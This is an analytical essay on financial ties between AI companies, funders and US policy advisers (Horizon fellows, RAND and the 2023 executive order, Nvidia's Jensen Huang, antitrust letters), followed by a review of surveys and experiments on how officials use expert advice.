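Scientists have worked in the US Congress on fellowships since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, runs a fellowship programme for AI and other emerging technologies. It trains people with technical skills and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon has paid fellows' salaries, so a congressional office with a small budget can get an expert at no cost. Fellows do ordinary staff work, such as explaining a bill to a senator or suggesting questions for a hearing.

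A funder can influence fellows' work without telling them what to write, by deciding which subjects deserve fellows and who will select them. One of Horizon's main funders is Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. When Politico reported on the fellows in October 2023, critics complained that people worried about future catastrophes would distract Congress from harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination. Horizon replied that it did not give its fellows a policy agenda, which may well be true but doesn't address the complaint about who gets chosen.

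Every fellow who finished the Horizon Institute's programme has stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile meant to attract donors. Applicants probably want such careers anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many fellows have them because of the programme.

A 1970 law also lets universities and some nonprofits lend employees to US federal agencies, initially for up to two years, and keep paying them. In 2022 Politico reported that a charitable venture of Eric Schmidt's had indirectly helped to pay people in Joe Biden's science office, and that the office's general counsel had raised ethical concerns. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil of OpenAI, who both kept their company jobs.

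Think tanks give future officials somewhere to work while their party is out of power. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded the Center for a New American Security in 2007, and two years later both had senior posts under Barack Obama. Richard Fontaine, who now runs the centre, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in June 2025. The trust is a small group of outsiders who can choose most of the company's directors. Its members own no shares in Anthropic, but Fontaine's centre studies chip export controls, which Anthropic lobbies for.

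Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology shows how quickly a new institution can supply a government with officials. Jason Matheny founded it in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy. By 2021 he and two of his colleagues, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, had moved to the Biden White House. Matheny became the National Security Council's coordinator for technology, a post Chhabra later held, and Buchanan became the White House's special adviser on AI. Matheny left in 2022 to run RAND.

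### From the White House to the AI companies

Chhabra is now head of national security policy at Anthropic. Sasha Baker, who was on Biden's NSC staff and then briefly ran policy at the Pentagon, has the same job at OpenAI. Both described their work in the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, hosted by their former colleague Colin Kahl. Baker talks to governments every day about how they could use AI and how criminals or enemies might. She said the job lets her "still be part of the same kinds of conversations" she had at the Pentagon. Chhabra tells officials what he expects AI to be able to do soon, and also works to get Anthropic's technology to them.

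An official may therefore hear about the danger and the product from the same person. This has some advantages, because Chhabra knows what an NSC staff member can use in a two-page memo and can ask the engineers he works with whether a claim is true. Few people in government or universities can do both.

The order of events suggests that these people held their views before the companies hired them. Chhabra coordinated the Biden administration's technology competition with China before he joined Anthropic, which favours strict export controls. Anthropic probably hired him partly because he already agreed with it. This still matters for policy, because a rich company can give a well-paid platform to people whose views suit it, while people with other views have to find one elsewhere.

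Buchanan became a professor at Johns Hopkins and took on private clients. He and Tantum Collins, who also worked on Biden's NSC staff, propose a deal in *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025). The government would help AI companies get electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies, and the companies would help the government understand AI and use it for national security. The article cites Anthropic's estimate that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, and the next sentence discloses that Buchanan advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. Readers can take that into account, but they don't learn who the other clients are or whether 50 gigawatts is a good estimate.

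### RAND and the executive order of 2023

Biden signed his main executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Under section 4, a company training a very large model had to tell the government about its plans, its security and the results of its safety tests. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations, about five times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, so the requirement covered only the next generation of models. Buchanan helped lead the work on the order.

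That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in the order. Days before the signing, Matheny had told his staff that RAND had helped with it. According to Politico, RAND employees gave the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, but a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about this the following September (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to Congress on September 19, 2023. The match is striking, but Alstott testified less than six weeks before the signing, when the drafting must have been well advanced. The White House may have adopted RAND's ideas, or Alstott, who used to work at the White House,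 may have recommended what he knew was coming.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for AI work in 2023, according to Cruz. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million of it as a gift in October, the month Biden signed the order. That gift can hardly have paid for much of the drafting, but the remaining $5.5 million or so came in April and could have. Matheny could spend both gifts as he saw fit. Open Philanthropy gave another $2.5 million for policy training and research, explaining that Matheny's earlier work in government and at Georgetown had impressed it (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*). It later added $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*).

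Cruz argued that RAND's friends in the industry stood to gain because the order would protect established AI companies. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. He also wrote that Matheny was an Anthropic trustee, but the company says Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Matheny was still a trustee, however, while the White House was writing the order.

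Other ties were closer than the letter suggested. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* noted. Moskovitz and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) lists Tallinn and Moskovitz's foundation among the donors to RAND's technology centre. So some funders of research on AI rules had also invested in a company that the rules would govern.

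RAND states beside its donor list that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Outsiders can see who the donors are, but they can't check this claim. Even if it is true, it rules out only interference, and a donor who shares a director's views can fund him without interfering. Matheny had worried about catastrophic risks for many years before these gifts, so the money probably let him hire more people without changing his views.

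The charge that the order favoured big companies is weaker. The reporting rule applied first to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while small companies were far below the threshold. It might have burdened newcomers later, as training a competitive model took more computing power, but having to report is much less restrictive than needing a licence that a regulator can refuse.

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could revoke it, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule but never finished it. The AI Safety Institute, which the department set up after the order, survived under a new name. RAND had influenced the text of a presidential decision faster than the US AI commission usually influenced the text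 of a law. It did so through a few officials its leaders knew, who left office when Biden did.

### Former officials against the antitrust bills

In September 2021, 12 former security officials asked the leaders of the House of Representatives to pause a package of bills that would limit the power of the largest technology companies. Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) first reported the letter. The signers included former defense secretary Leon Panetta and two former directors of national intelligence, Dan Coats and John Negroponte. They argued that restricting only American companies would help Chinese ones, and that Congress should first study the effect on national security. The Hill's *Former national security officials warn antitrust bills could help China* quotes them as saying that regulation should not come "at the expense of U.S.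 economic and national security".

Politico then examined the signers' finances and found that all 12 had ties to major technology companies, as the Daily Caller News Foundation recounts. They had worked with the companies directly or served with organisations that took the companies' money. Some ties were indirect, such as Coats's work advising the law firm King & Spalding, which had represented Google before the House antitrust subcommittee, according to The Western Journal's *Internet Watchdog Says Ex-Intelligence Community Officials Are Echoing Big Tech Talking Points*.

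The American Economic Liberties Project (2021), which campaigns against monopolies, told the same House leaders in October that the signers were asking Washington to protect monopolists as national champions. The president of the Internet Accountability Project, another critic, said such experts did not want to "bite the hand that feeds them", but the group had itself taken money from Oracle, a rival of Google.

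None of this settles whether the bills would have helped China. The signers knew a great deal about Chinese espionage, but their main claim was about competition and innovation, and a career in intelligence gives no special authority on those subjects. In April 2022, a second group of former officials wrote a more specific letter, warning that a rule giving outsiders equal access to the big platforms could let foreign adversaries into American software and hardware. A congressional lawyer could compare that warning with the wording of the bill and, if it was right, add an exception. Jeh Johnson, a former homeland security secretary, helped draft the letter, and his law firm, Paul, Weiss (2022), announced it. The firm's lawyers had defended Apple in an antitrust trial the year before.

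The main bills never reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The companies also spent heavily on lobbying, and several California Democrats disliked the bills anyway, so nobody can say how much the letters contributed to that outcome.

Schmidt had a more direct interest while he chaired the US AI commission. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and funds connected with him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies during his tenure. It found no sign that he had broken any rule. He had to disclose his finances, but only confidentially. Anthropic named him among its first investors in May 2021, two months after the commission published its final report and five months before it closed.

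The commission wanted much more public money for AI, which would benefit owners of AI companies. Schmidt could reasonably answer that Congress wanted commissioners who knew the industry, and that people who know it usually have investments in it. But the public could have judged his advice better if it had known in 2021 about the AI investments that CNBC reported in 2022.

### Nvidia's chief executive and the president

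Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Mukherjee (2025), in *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*, describes Huang's lobbying against the ban. Huang met Trump at his Florida club, spoke to Congress and found an ally in David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. He argued the ban would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers and weaken American leadership. In July he met Trump in the Oval Office, and within days the administration reversed the ban.

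Officials linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, while unnamed insiders credited Huang. Both explanations could be right, since China's control of the magnets gave Trump a reason to concede something, and Huang may have persuaded him that chips were a minor concession. Trump also said that month that he had once thought of breaking up Nvidia, before he "learned the facts". By that December Huang had helped win broader access to the Chinese market, and in October 2026 he was still advising the president on AI, according to Khaleej Times.

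Huang had a large financial interest in the question. He owned 3.61 per cent of Nvidia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*. At a market value of $4 trillion, that stake is worth about $144 billion. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales to customers based in China at $7.9 billion in the three months to July 26, 2026, or about 8 per cent of its revenue.

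Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, 2026, after press reports about two affairs, one of them with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of passing information to Beijing. China's foreign ministry denied the allegation. Trump called for Huang's return on November 22, and the board reinstated him the next day, Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. The board had turned down Huang's offer to return six days earlier, according to Mint's *‘We will continue to grow’*, but now cited advice from senior officials that he posed no national security risk.

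The administration thus vouched for Huang, who advises it on sales it is supposed to police. The Commerce Department has investigated an Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, over possible smuggling, though nobody has accused Huang or Nvidia of it. Trump himself bought a small stake in Nvidia, worth between $1 million and $5 million, in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Trump Scrambles to Control Nvidia Leadership as Scandal Balloons*, a hostile account that cites his financial disclosures. Nvidia's board has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance (Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*), but the committee has no reason to object if Huang helps to loosen the export rules.

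Sacks worked for the White House part-time while remaining a technology investor. He sold many of his holdings, and the White House gave him waivers to work on policy that could affect those he kept. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest and said that government service had cost him money.

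### Knowledge and self-interest

On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Anthropic's Jack Clark had spoken at the council's first meeting on AI in July 2023 and urged governments not to leave the technology to companies. The diplomats had good reason to invite all three, because company heads know about models that nobody outside has seen and failures that their engineers have only recently noticed.

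AI executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also stand to gain or lose more than anyone from what governments do next, and it isn't always clear which policies would benefit them. An executive who asks for regulation may be accepting a cost, or may expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more. An executive who warns that a model is dangerously capable is also telling customers that it is capable. Unlike the biologists who gave up their work on mirror life, Altman and Amodei still run companies that build what they warn about. Both could answer that less careful people would carry on if they stopped, which might be true but also serves their interests.

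Motives are also a poor guide to chip policy. Huang wants to sell chips to China, Chhabra wants strict export controls, and each says his policy is good for American security. Chhabra told Kahl that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, that the lead might be around 18 months if Chinese companies stopped training on the answers of American models, and that China could well be ahead by now if there had been no controls. Anthropic gains from the controls Chhabra recommends because its Chinese competitors are short of chips, and Nvidia gains from the sales Huang recommends. An official who ignored everyone with a financial interest would lose two of the best-informed witnesses, but can't follow the advice of both because it conflicts. The official needs somebody else to test the claims, for instance by measuring how far behind the Chinese models are.

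### Rules and remedies

American law treats advisers differently according to their status, and the people with the largest interests are sometimes the least restricted.

| Status | Financial disclosure | Must stay out of decisions that affect their own wealth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior full-time official | Public | Yes, unless the government grants a waiver | Chhabra on the NSC staff |
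| Part-time "special government employee" | Usually confidential | Yes, unless the government grants a waiver | Sacks as AI adviser |
| Private person whom the president consults | None | No | Huang |
| President | Public | No | Trump |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt, but the experimental evidence for it is discouraging. In "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly. Advisers who had looked more closely suggested values, and some earned more when the guess was too high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough, so their guesses were less accurate than when the incentive was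 secret. An official with a staff can check advice more thoroughly than these volunteers could, but disclosure still seems to help mainly when it prompts someone to check.

Disclosure also gets lost as an expert moves between audiences. Buchanan told readers of *Foreign Affairs* about his work for Anthropic. But *Ex-White House AI advisor weighs in on national security* (Smith, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026), the summary of an NPR interview about Huang's return and chip exports, identifies him only as a Biden administration adviser. NPR may have mentioned the work on the air, or he may no longer have been working for Anthropic.

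Cooling-off periods limit what former officials can do for a new employer. Senior American officials generally may not lobby their old department for a year, and no former official may ever represent a company in a specific dispute or contract that they handled for the government. They can still take the job and tell their new colleagues whom to call and what to say. An order by Biden made his appointees promise to wait two years before lobbying, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office. In Britain, former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, on condition that he did not lobby the government for them within two years of leaving office. The committee that set the condition could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government abolished the committee that month.

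Some evidence suggests that lobbying clients pay for personal contacts, which supports a waiting period. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in "Revolving Door Lobbyists" (2012) that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. They had lost a contact in the Senate but none of their expertise. The hope of a later job does not always make officials lenient. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those heading for private law firms had mostly been tougher, probably to show their skill. The exceptions were lawyers who joined Washington firms that defended clients against the commission. Neither study covers AI, where a long waiting period could stop engineers from entering government.

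Governments can pay their own experts. Buchanan and Collins say that the Biden administration hired hundreds of AI specialists and that many left or lost their jobs in 2025. Pay is one obstacle, since most American civil servants earn less than $200,000 and a good AI researcher can earn several times that. In 1984 Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment published a study concluding that a near-perfect defence against missiles was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the study, and it refused. Reagan's missile defence programme went ahead anyway, and Congress closed the office in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. The office's refusal is some evidence that government-paid experts can give independent advice, but they depended on Congress to keep employing them.

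Independent testers have the most direct evidence in their favour, because they sometimes find problems the companies missed. In 2025 the Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, found two flaws in an OpenAI agent that together let an attacker take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. On Kahl's podcast, Chhabra said the government itself was now testing the safeguards on the most capable public models, and Baker said OpenAI was discussing with officials how to measure both capabilities and safeguards.

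Testers still depend on the companies for access, and many come from the same small group of people. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded an organisation that tests AI models and sat on Anthropic's trust. He left the trust in April 2024 to avoid a conflict of interest when he became head of AI safety at the government's institute. It would have been hard to find somebody as qualified who had never worked with the companies. If the government publishes a tester's method, other researchers can check the measurement by repeating it, whoever used to employ the tester, but they cannot check a conversation between Huang and Trump in this way.

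## What surveys and experiments show about officials' use of advice

Researchers can ask large numbers of officials how they use advice, although nobody outside the Oval Office can check what Jensen Huang's advice changed there. Researchers can also give information to only some officials and compare what they do with what the others do. The surveys have covered hundreds of American security officials, while the main experiments have involved Brazilian mayors and people who work on aid programmes.

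### What American officials say they use

For *What Do Policymakers Want From Us?* (2014), the political scientists Avey and Desch asked senior American security officials how they used academic research. They looked for everyone who had held a senior policy post in the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies or the National Security Council under either George Bush or Bill Clinton. They found contact details for 915 people, and 234 completed the survey in 2011. Brent Scowcroft signed the invitation, which the researchers considered indispensable to getting so many replies.

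About 45 per cent of the officials said they related the arguments of social science to their own work at least a few times a week, but only 27 per cent used its evidence that often. Sixty-nine per cent said the arguments mostly provided intellectual background, while 13 per cent said the arguments applied directly. This resembles the influence Haas described, in which experts shape how ministers understand a problem. Such influence is hard to trace because an official may absorb an idea and forget where it came from.

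The officials preferred research about particular places and events. Two-thirds called studies of a region very useful and 60 per cent said the same of contemporary case studies, compared with 18 per cent for quantitative analysis and 4 per cent for formal mathematical models. The gap between what scholars produced and what officials wanted tended to be wider among more educated officials. Avey and Desch thought this was because people who know advanced techniques also know the limits of those techniques. Their explanation fits their data better than the broader one in a commentary published by LSE (2014), which was that the more officials know about a subject, the less they believe experts.

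Scientists who warn about dangerous technologies have a particular problem with these officials, only 3 per cent of whom had trained mainly in natural science or computing. Only 15 per cent thought those subjects very useful to policymakers, compared with 70 per cent for history. Many of the officials worked on regions or alliances, where biology seldom comes up, so the low rating doesn't mean they would ignore a virologist during an epidemic, though the virologist would probably have to explain the basics first.

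*2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch 2013) also printed officials' examples of good and bad research. Several praised Thomas Schelling, one of the main theorists of arms control and deterrence. Another official, asked for an example of useless research, named the "nuclear winter" thesis and called its inventor an idiot who had wanted to defeat Ronald Reagan's policy. That is one person's opinion, but it shows how long the quarrel over Carl Sagan's motives lasted.

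Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* points out that most respondents were fairly senior and came from the Defense Department, although junior officials often make more use of research. A junior official might read a paper and put its argument in a memo. The senior official who reads the memo could honestly say that academic papers never affected the decision.

### When officials look for research

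In the winter of 2017–18, the survey project at the College of William and Mary that had helped Avey and Desch questioned a larger group. TRIP (2018) received answers from 625 people who had worked on security, trade or development under Clinton, George W. Bush or Barack Obama. More than half said they related social science to their work at least a few times a week. The questions and the mix of officials differed from those in 2011, so this doesn't show that use had grown.

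This time the researchers also asked when it was important to seek out academic work.

| Reason for seeking research | Called it very important | Where it fits in a decision |
|---|---|---|
| To get an outside perspective | 52% | Noticing a problem and framing the options |
| To help solve a new policy problem | 47% | Framing the options |
| To provide technical expertise | 40% | Framing the options or carrying them out |
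| To provide outside support for a policy | 33% | Winning agreement |
| To evaluate a policy's effects | 26% | After the decision |

Officials therefore seem to value scholars most before they have settled on a policy. This is encouraging for experts on new technologies, because the problems these technologies raise are nearly always new to officials. But a third of the officials also thought it very important to find outside support for a policy, and an expert they call for that purpose may be helping to defend a choice they have already made.

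Lack of time was the obstacle officials most often called very significant (56 per cent), followed by work that was too abstract (45 per cent) and work that came too late (35 per cent). Only 11 per cent said the same of too much quantitative analysis. Officials also relied heavily on sources that scholars don't write for. Some 70 per cent called classified reports very important and 63 per cent said so of newspapers and magazines, compared with 42 per cent for think tank reports, 19 per cent for scholarly articles and 7 per cent for academic books. A scientist with a warning might reach more officials through a newspaper column than a journal article.

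The same survey included an experiment. The researchers told each official that 52, 74 or 93 per cent of international relations experts had concluded that a policy would benefit the United States, and assigned the figure at random. Among officials given the 52 per cent figure, 27 per cent said it would make them more likely to support the policy. This rose to 56 per cent among those given 74 per cent, and 77 per cent among those given 93 per cent. Each group had at least 180 members, so the 50-point difference between the lowest and highest results has a margin of error of about 9 points.

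However, the question did not name the policy or mention any cost or opponents. Officials who say that a consensus would sway them may be describing how they would react if nothing else were at stake. When Harry Truman overruled his atomic advisers in 1950, he knew that they agreed with one another, but he had also heard from the Joint Chiefs.

In *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?*, Avey, Desch and colleagues (2021) concluded from the survey that officials often engage with academic ideas and that scholars' findings can change officials' views. They also found important differences between security officials and those in trade and development, which they attributed to the nature of the officials' work. TRIP's totals combine all three groups, so the figures above may overstate or understate how much security officials use research.

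A third survey, reported in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023), found that 76 per cent of respondents wanted university scholars to act as informal advisers, as Matthew Meselson did in 1969, while only 30 per cent wanted them as formal participants. Of the 3,579 people contacted, 291 replied, or about 8 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in 2011. People who like academic research are probably more willing to fill in an academic's questionnaire, and with so few replies this bias could be large.

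Respondents to the 2022 survey also chose the three foreign policy issues they thought mattered most. China's rising power was the most common choice, at 74 per cent, while only 7 per cent chose the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The list did not include pandemics or AI, and ChatGPT came out while the survey was open.

### Newer surveys on AI and China

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed security professionals about AI. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, says the survey examined how they weigh dangers such as losing control of advanced AI against the strategic need to use it. Respondents quoted in the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* criticized their own institutions, saying that senior officials lacked technical expertise and that the government relied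 on industry voices, with "no independent capacity for evaluation".

These comments, from people in a position to know, support the worry that officials can't test what AI companies tell them. But a sample of 111 is small, and the think tank chose which comments to publish. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). That group campaigned for a pause in AI training in 2023, so it had an interest in the subject.

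People may also hide what they think from colleagues. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals about China and ran a survey experiment with nearly 500. They found a wider range of opinions than talk of a rigid Washington consensus suggests. Yet many participants saw "groupthink" or what they called "hawkflation", and about a quarter of the survey respondents reported professional pressure. If such pressure keeps officials quiet about doubts they share, an outside expert who voices those doubts might find more support in private than in a meeting.

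### How officials talk about catastrophic risk

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people about how officials think about catastrophic risk as a category, which none of the surveys above asked about. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes. Some interviewees worked for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others for companies and civil society groups. All dealt with AI or biotechnology, though not all worked on catastrophes. Nathan and Hyams sorted the answers into four themes.

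The first theme was scepticism about existing safeguards. An adviser interviewed in late 2019 predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after one had happened, just as the United States rethought its security only after the September 2001 attacks. Covid appeared within weeks or months of the interview. Someone who wrote AI policy could not say how governments would respond to a large international AI crisis.

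Nathan and Hyams called the second theme realism. Interviewees blamed the neglect of catastrophic risks on competition between states, short budget cycles and rivalry between agencies. A health security specialist said that a government producing something scarce in a crisis would have to serve its own citizens first, whatever agreements it had signed. But the interviewees didn't think power politics explained everything. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next task. On that view, politicians neglect these risks partly by accident, and a well-timed reminder might help.

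The third theme was the influence of individuals, especially through their choice of words. One interviewee said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury wants to know what that means and what return it will get, but there is no standard definition. Another thought the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders, and proposed "tail end risk mitigation" instead, which is closer to terms they already use. A former civil servant hoped that within a few years he could tell a four-star general he worked on existential risk without looking like "a doomsday prepper".

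Several interviewees also said that speeches and articles by famous policy figures were influential. Nathan and Hyams cite Henry Kissinger's 2018 essay on AI as an example, which is modest evidence that the essay was influential.

The most concrete story came from someone who tries to influence legislators. He persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take one kind of catastrophic risk more seriously, then helped the aide change a few words in a directive, which led to a significant amount of money going to research on ethics. He said the member didn't really care about or understand these issues. He succeeded through staff work, as the AI commission did when it drafted amendments for Congress.

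The last theme was governing risks through research funders, professional codes, insurers and investors rather than through government. Some interviewees found this more promising than reforming their own institutions. One warned that strict rules in one country might just send companies elsewhere.

Between them, the interviewees wanted people who brought them catastrophic risks to use familiar terms, state a cost and a benefit, and propose something achievable soon. They also advised starting early, before political positions harden. Nathan and Hyams think this advice can help when officials have overlooked a danger, but won't do much when powerful states or industries oppose a remedy. The histories of mirror life and nuclear winter fit that distinction fairly well. Nathan and Hyams also think the phrase "global catastrophic risk" may put off officials but help build public support.

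The sixteen interviewees can't represent every government, and the researchers found them through trusted contacts who recommended others. People who have spent their careers trying to influence policy also have reason to believe that individuals can influence it. The interviews are more useful for explaining why a warning might fail than for measuring how often one succeeds.

### Mayors, aid officials and new evidence

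In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues measured what officials did, not just what they said. At a 2016 convention in Brasília, they invited 881 randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters lead more taxpayers to pay. Another 937 mayors got no invitation. Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipalities were sending the letters.

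Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used reminder letters by 10 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32 per cent among municipalities whose mayors were not invited. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors came, so the average effect of an invitation was about 4 points (0.379 × 10). The researchers chose whom to invite at random, so they can attribute the difference to the session with some confidence. They are less sure why the session worked. It may have persuaded mayors with evidence, reminded them that unpaid taxes were a problem, or simply told them that the letters existed.

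In a separate experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities estimated how much a programme for young children would help, and could then pay to see the results of a real study. They paid with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, giving up tickets worth about $36 on average. They valued larger studies more, and most moved their estimates towards the results, but about a quarter left theirs unchanged.

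In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) looked more closely at how people revise their estimates. At workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, 162 of 526 eligible participants completed the survey. They included government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. Vivalt and Coville asked them how likely various effects of a programme were, showed them new results, and asked again.

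The standard for comparison was Bayes' rule. Under this rule, a person whose old estimate has variance *v* should move a fraction *v*/(*v* + *s*) of the way towards the result of a new study with variance *s*. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 points, with a variance of 4, and then sees a study that found 5 points. The official should move halfway, to 4 points, if the study's variance is also 4, but only a quarter of the way, to 3.5, if the study is much less precise, with a variance of 12.

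Participants paid too little attention to this difference in precision. They also changed their views more after good news than after bad news. Vivalt and Coville calculate that the two biases could lead people to expect almost 10 per cent more from a programme than Bayes' rule would justify. People's range of plausible effects was also 31 per cent too narrow. Researchers had much the same biases as officials. The bias towards good news is less certain than the neglect of precision, because Hjort and colleagues found little sign of it among mayors, though their test was not very precise.

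Neither team studied national security. A mayor can adopt reminder letters alone, at little cost, without objections from a rival country or an army, and can measure the extra tax revenue within a year or two. Someone deciding whether to limit AI has none of these advantages. The result for mayors probably applies best to measures that cost little and face little opposition, such as the footnote against funding mirror organisms.

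The neglect of precision may be more general, since both officials and researchers showed it. It would matter a great deal for catastrophic risks, because estimates of them are unusually imprecise. An official might treat a guess about extinction much like a measurement from a large trial. Security officials' overconfidence in their own probability judgements would make the problem worse. Vivalt and Coville found that people did better when they saw a study's sample size rather than a statistical range, but showing sample sizes won't help with a danger that has no past cases to sample.

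### Advisers and presidents

Outside experts usually have to work through officials, so it matters whether those officials affect a leader's choices. In "Informing the Leader" (2022), the political scientist Robert Schub analysed several thousand American documents from Cold War crises. He argues that presidents have too little time to collect information themselves, so they leave the job to departments with different specialities. Diplomats told presidents more about the other side's politics and intentions, while defence officials told them more about military forces. A president who listens mainly to one department may therefore be well informed about only the political or only the military side of a crisis. A danger that no department is responsible for, such as an AI system out of anyone's control, may get little attention.

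Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Schub studied actual decisions in "Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making" (2024). They collected records of 2,685 discussions between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and used machine learning to estimate how readily 1,134 participants favoured force. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a confrontational policy, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views.

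This is good evidence that the advisers at a meeting affect the decision, but presidents choose those advisers. A president already leaning towards force may appoint hawks or invite more of them, and the researchers could not assign advisers at random. They also measured advisers' attitudes to force, not their knowledge of a technology. Still, their results suggest that an expert who persuades a regular participant in such meetings, or becomes one, has a better chance of affecting the decision.

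### What each method can measure

| Method | What researchers observed | Was it a real decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of American officials | Officials' own accounts of how they use research | No |
| Question about expert agreement | Stated willingness to support an unnamed policy | No |
| Interviews on catastrophic risk | Opinions about why warnings succeed or fail | No |
| Experiment at development workshops | Changes in estimates within one sitting | No |
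| Experiment with mayors | Use of reminder letters up to two years later | Yes, about local taxes |
| Records of presidential discussions | Confrontational or cooperative choices | Yes, about foreign policy, but without random assignment |

Officials say they use research, and experiments make this more believable by showing that information can change beliefs and sometimes policy. But none of these researchers measured whether expert advice changed a security decision about a catastrophic risk. Recent work comes closer, though mostly in subject. The Institute for Security and Technology asked about loss of control, but collected only opinions. Scholten and Zhirkov (2025), in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, ran the same experiment on State Department employees and the public, but tested which policies participants preferred, not how they used advice.

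One obstacle to measuring the effect of advice is that governments make very few such decisions. Suppose advice raised the chance of adopting a measure from 32 to 42 per cent, as the session did for mayors. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need roughly 360 decisions made with the advice and 360 made without it (7.84 × (0.32 × 0.68 + 0.42 × 0.58) / 0.1² in each group). That total is more than the number of comparable decisions any president will make about germ weapons or runaway AI.

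Staff make smaller decisions much more often. A think tank that planned to brief 200 congressional offices on AI could randomly choose 100 to brief first, then compare the questions, letters and amendments each group wrote over the next few months. With only 100 offices in each group, the study would detect a large effect but could easily miss an effect of 10 percentage points. It would also cover only the early stages of a decision, and the offices might behave differently if they knew they were being studied.
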